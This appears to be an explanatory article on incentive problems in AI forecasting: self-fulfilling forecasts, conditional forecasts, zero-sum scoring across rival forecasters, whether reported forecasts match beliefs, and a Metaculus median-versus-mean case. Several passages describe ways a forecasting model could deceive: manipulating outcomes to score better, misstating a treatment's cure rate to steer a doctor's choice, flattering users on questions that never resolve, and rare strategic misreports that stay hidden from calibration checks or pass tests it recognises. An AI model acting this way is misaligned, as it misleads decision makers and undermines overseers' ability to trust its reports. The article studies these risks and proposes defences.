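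Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists ways a model could still come to exploit its influence. It might search for the forecast with the best expected score, and keep doing so after deployment, when its forecasts do affect outcomes. Developers or customers might also keep choosing the models with the best records, and some of those records could be good because the models made events more predictable. This could happen without anyone intending it. Hudson presents these as possibilities, not observed cases.

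### Forecasts for each possible decision

If a forecast affects the outcome only through a decision, the forecaster can give a separate forecast for each option. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above one half. No single forecast can be correct, because a high one leads to distancing, which prevents the cases, and a low one leads to no distancing and many cases. But the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it.

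These *conditional forecasts* can give the forecaster a new reason to lie. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%, and a doctor will choose whichever has the better forecast. With honest forecasts, the doctor chooses A, and the forecaster's expected log score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B, whose results are easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The false forecast for A is never scored, because nobody observes what A would have done. The example, with different labels, comes from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who showed in 2010 that no score that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast.

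One solution is to pay the forecaster in proportion to how well things turn out, as with the concert organizer. The decision maker then has to put a value on every outcome. Boeken and colleagues add a suitably scaled proper score to this payment so that the forecaster also has a strict incentive to be accurate. Another solution is for the decision maker to choose at random occasionally, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but few doctors would knowingly give a patient the worse treatment.

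Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and give each one its own score minus the average of the others' scores. If two forecasters both understate treatment A, either can gain by telling the truth about it, because the doctor then chooses A and the other forecaster's error lowers its expected score. Neither gains by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps both equally. This would also remove the temptation in the fuel example. If one forecaster announces 80% and drivers act on it, a rival who privately recorded 70% has a lower expected squared error, 0.200 against 0.205. Subtracting a group mean in reinforcement learning should have a similar effect if all the rollouts are scored on the same outcome, the one that the published forecast influenced.

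Hudson proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum form can make the forecasters honest about the best option. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Hudson also trained small models in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and let the training take account of each forecast's effect on the decision. Without the zero-sum reward, forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum reward, both accuracy and results kept improving. The reward also removed most of the manipulation from a model that had already learned to manipulate. These results don't show how well the method would work with language models and real decisions.

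### Reports and beliefs

The reward depends only on a report and an outcome, so it doesn't measure what a model believes. Still, a good argument suggests that a well-trained forecaster reports its beliefs. Suppose a model's internal calculations support 30% for some kind of question, but it reports 40%. The gap adds 0.01 to its average Brier score, and with enough questions training will remove it. More generally, any information in the network that could improve the forecasts would end up in the reports, if training could find a way to use it. On this view, a fully trained forecaster has no internal estimate better than the one it reports.

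The argument applies only to the kinds of questions in the training data, and only to errors large enough to stand out from the noise. It doesn't cover questions that never get an answer, such as whether a war would have started under a different president. A model that reports its best estimate on every question earns the same reward and has the same calibration record as one that does so only when an answer will eventually arrive, and otherwise tells users what they want to hear. The first model may be more likely to emerge from training, because one rule for all questions is simpler than two, but the score itself gives no reason to expect it.

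Even for questions that have answers, the evidence is mixed on whether calibration transfers to new kinds of questions. Damani and colleagues' model was far better calibrated on the dataset it trained on than on others, and Chandak and colleagues' free-text training didn't carry over to yes-or-no questions. One likely reason is that calibration depends partly on knowing how often the answer is "yes" in a particular source of questions. A model that has learned to give low forecasts because most events in news questions don't happen could give forecasts that are much too low for a doctor's list of likely diagnoses.

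Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if A happens, how likely is B?"). Experts at the institute told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that AI systems were probably still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

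Causal questions are harder to check, because only one of the two possible histories takes place. The institute's researchers are using the strategy game *Freeciv* to observe both. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to see how much the change affects the outcome. The experiment can show whether a system that forecasts ordinary outcomes well also does well on conditional and causal questions, though a game is easier to forecast than the world.

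Forecasters with a good general record can still do badly on a particular subject, even one with many resolvable questions. Alexander reports that human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but a run of misses in the same direction suggests a bias. Some experts doubt that AI progress is a special problem for forecasters.

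The hardest case is a model that has goals besides forecasting well. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a model can pursue a different objective on new predictions even if training set the right incentives. Such a model might forecast honestly on nearly every question and misreport only where the answer would affect its other goals. If it reports 40% instead of its actual estimate of 10% on one forecast out of 1,000, its average expected Brier score rises by 0.00009, far too little for anyone to notice. A calibration record can therefore show that a model is usually reliable, but it can't rule out a rare misreport on an important question.

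Experimenters could test part of this by telling a model that certain questions will never resolve, while secretly holding the answers. If its calibration got worse on those questions, its honesty would depend on expecting a check. A model that recognized the test could still pass it. Users can also check whether a model's answers are consistent, for example whether its probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%. This can reveal careless answers before the outcome is known, but it would miss false answers that are consistent with each other.

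### An honest median, misread

An honest forecast made under a proper score can also mislead if the reader mistakes one summary of the distribution for another. In 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus asked how many people would catch monkeypox that year. The site combined its users' probability distributions and displayed the median, about 248,000 infections, as the "community prediction". The combined distribution also gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million infections.

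A health agency whose costs rise in proportion to the number of cases needs the mean. The top tenth of the distribution starts at 4.95 million infections, so it alone contributes at least 495,000 to the mean, twice the displayed median. The blog post *Metaculus and medians* estimates the mean at about 1.73 million, seven times the median. For deaths, the median was 541 and the mean about 2,316. An agency that budgeted for the median would have had about an even chance of setting aside enough money, but would have greatly underestimated its average costs.

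The post also gives reasons for displaying the median. If a few users enter absurdly high numbers as a joke, the mean can become several times larger, while the median hardly moves. The mean also isn't useful for some questions, such as what year a certain kind of AI will arrive, because a small chance that it takes thousands of years would dominate the mean. In the discussion below the post, its author suggests displaying both for quantities that can vary by factors of ten or more, so that readers can choose the one they need.

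A displayed mean would also depend heavily on parts of the distribution that users didn't choose. Users chose a median and the range for the middle half of the distribution, and the site's formula filled in the rest. One forecast with a middle range of 743,000 to 15 million had a mean of nearly twice the upper figure, which the user may never have considered. The estimate of 1.73 million leaves out everything above the 95th percentile. Including outcomes up to the 99th raises it to about 4.7 million, so nearly two thirds of that mean comes from outcomes between those percentiles, which users probably thought about least. Metaculus could instead ask for the mean and score it with squared error, but the scores would then depend mostly on the few questions with enormous outcomes.
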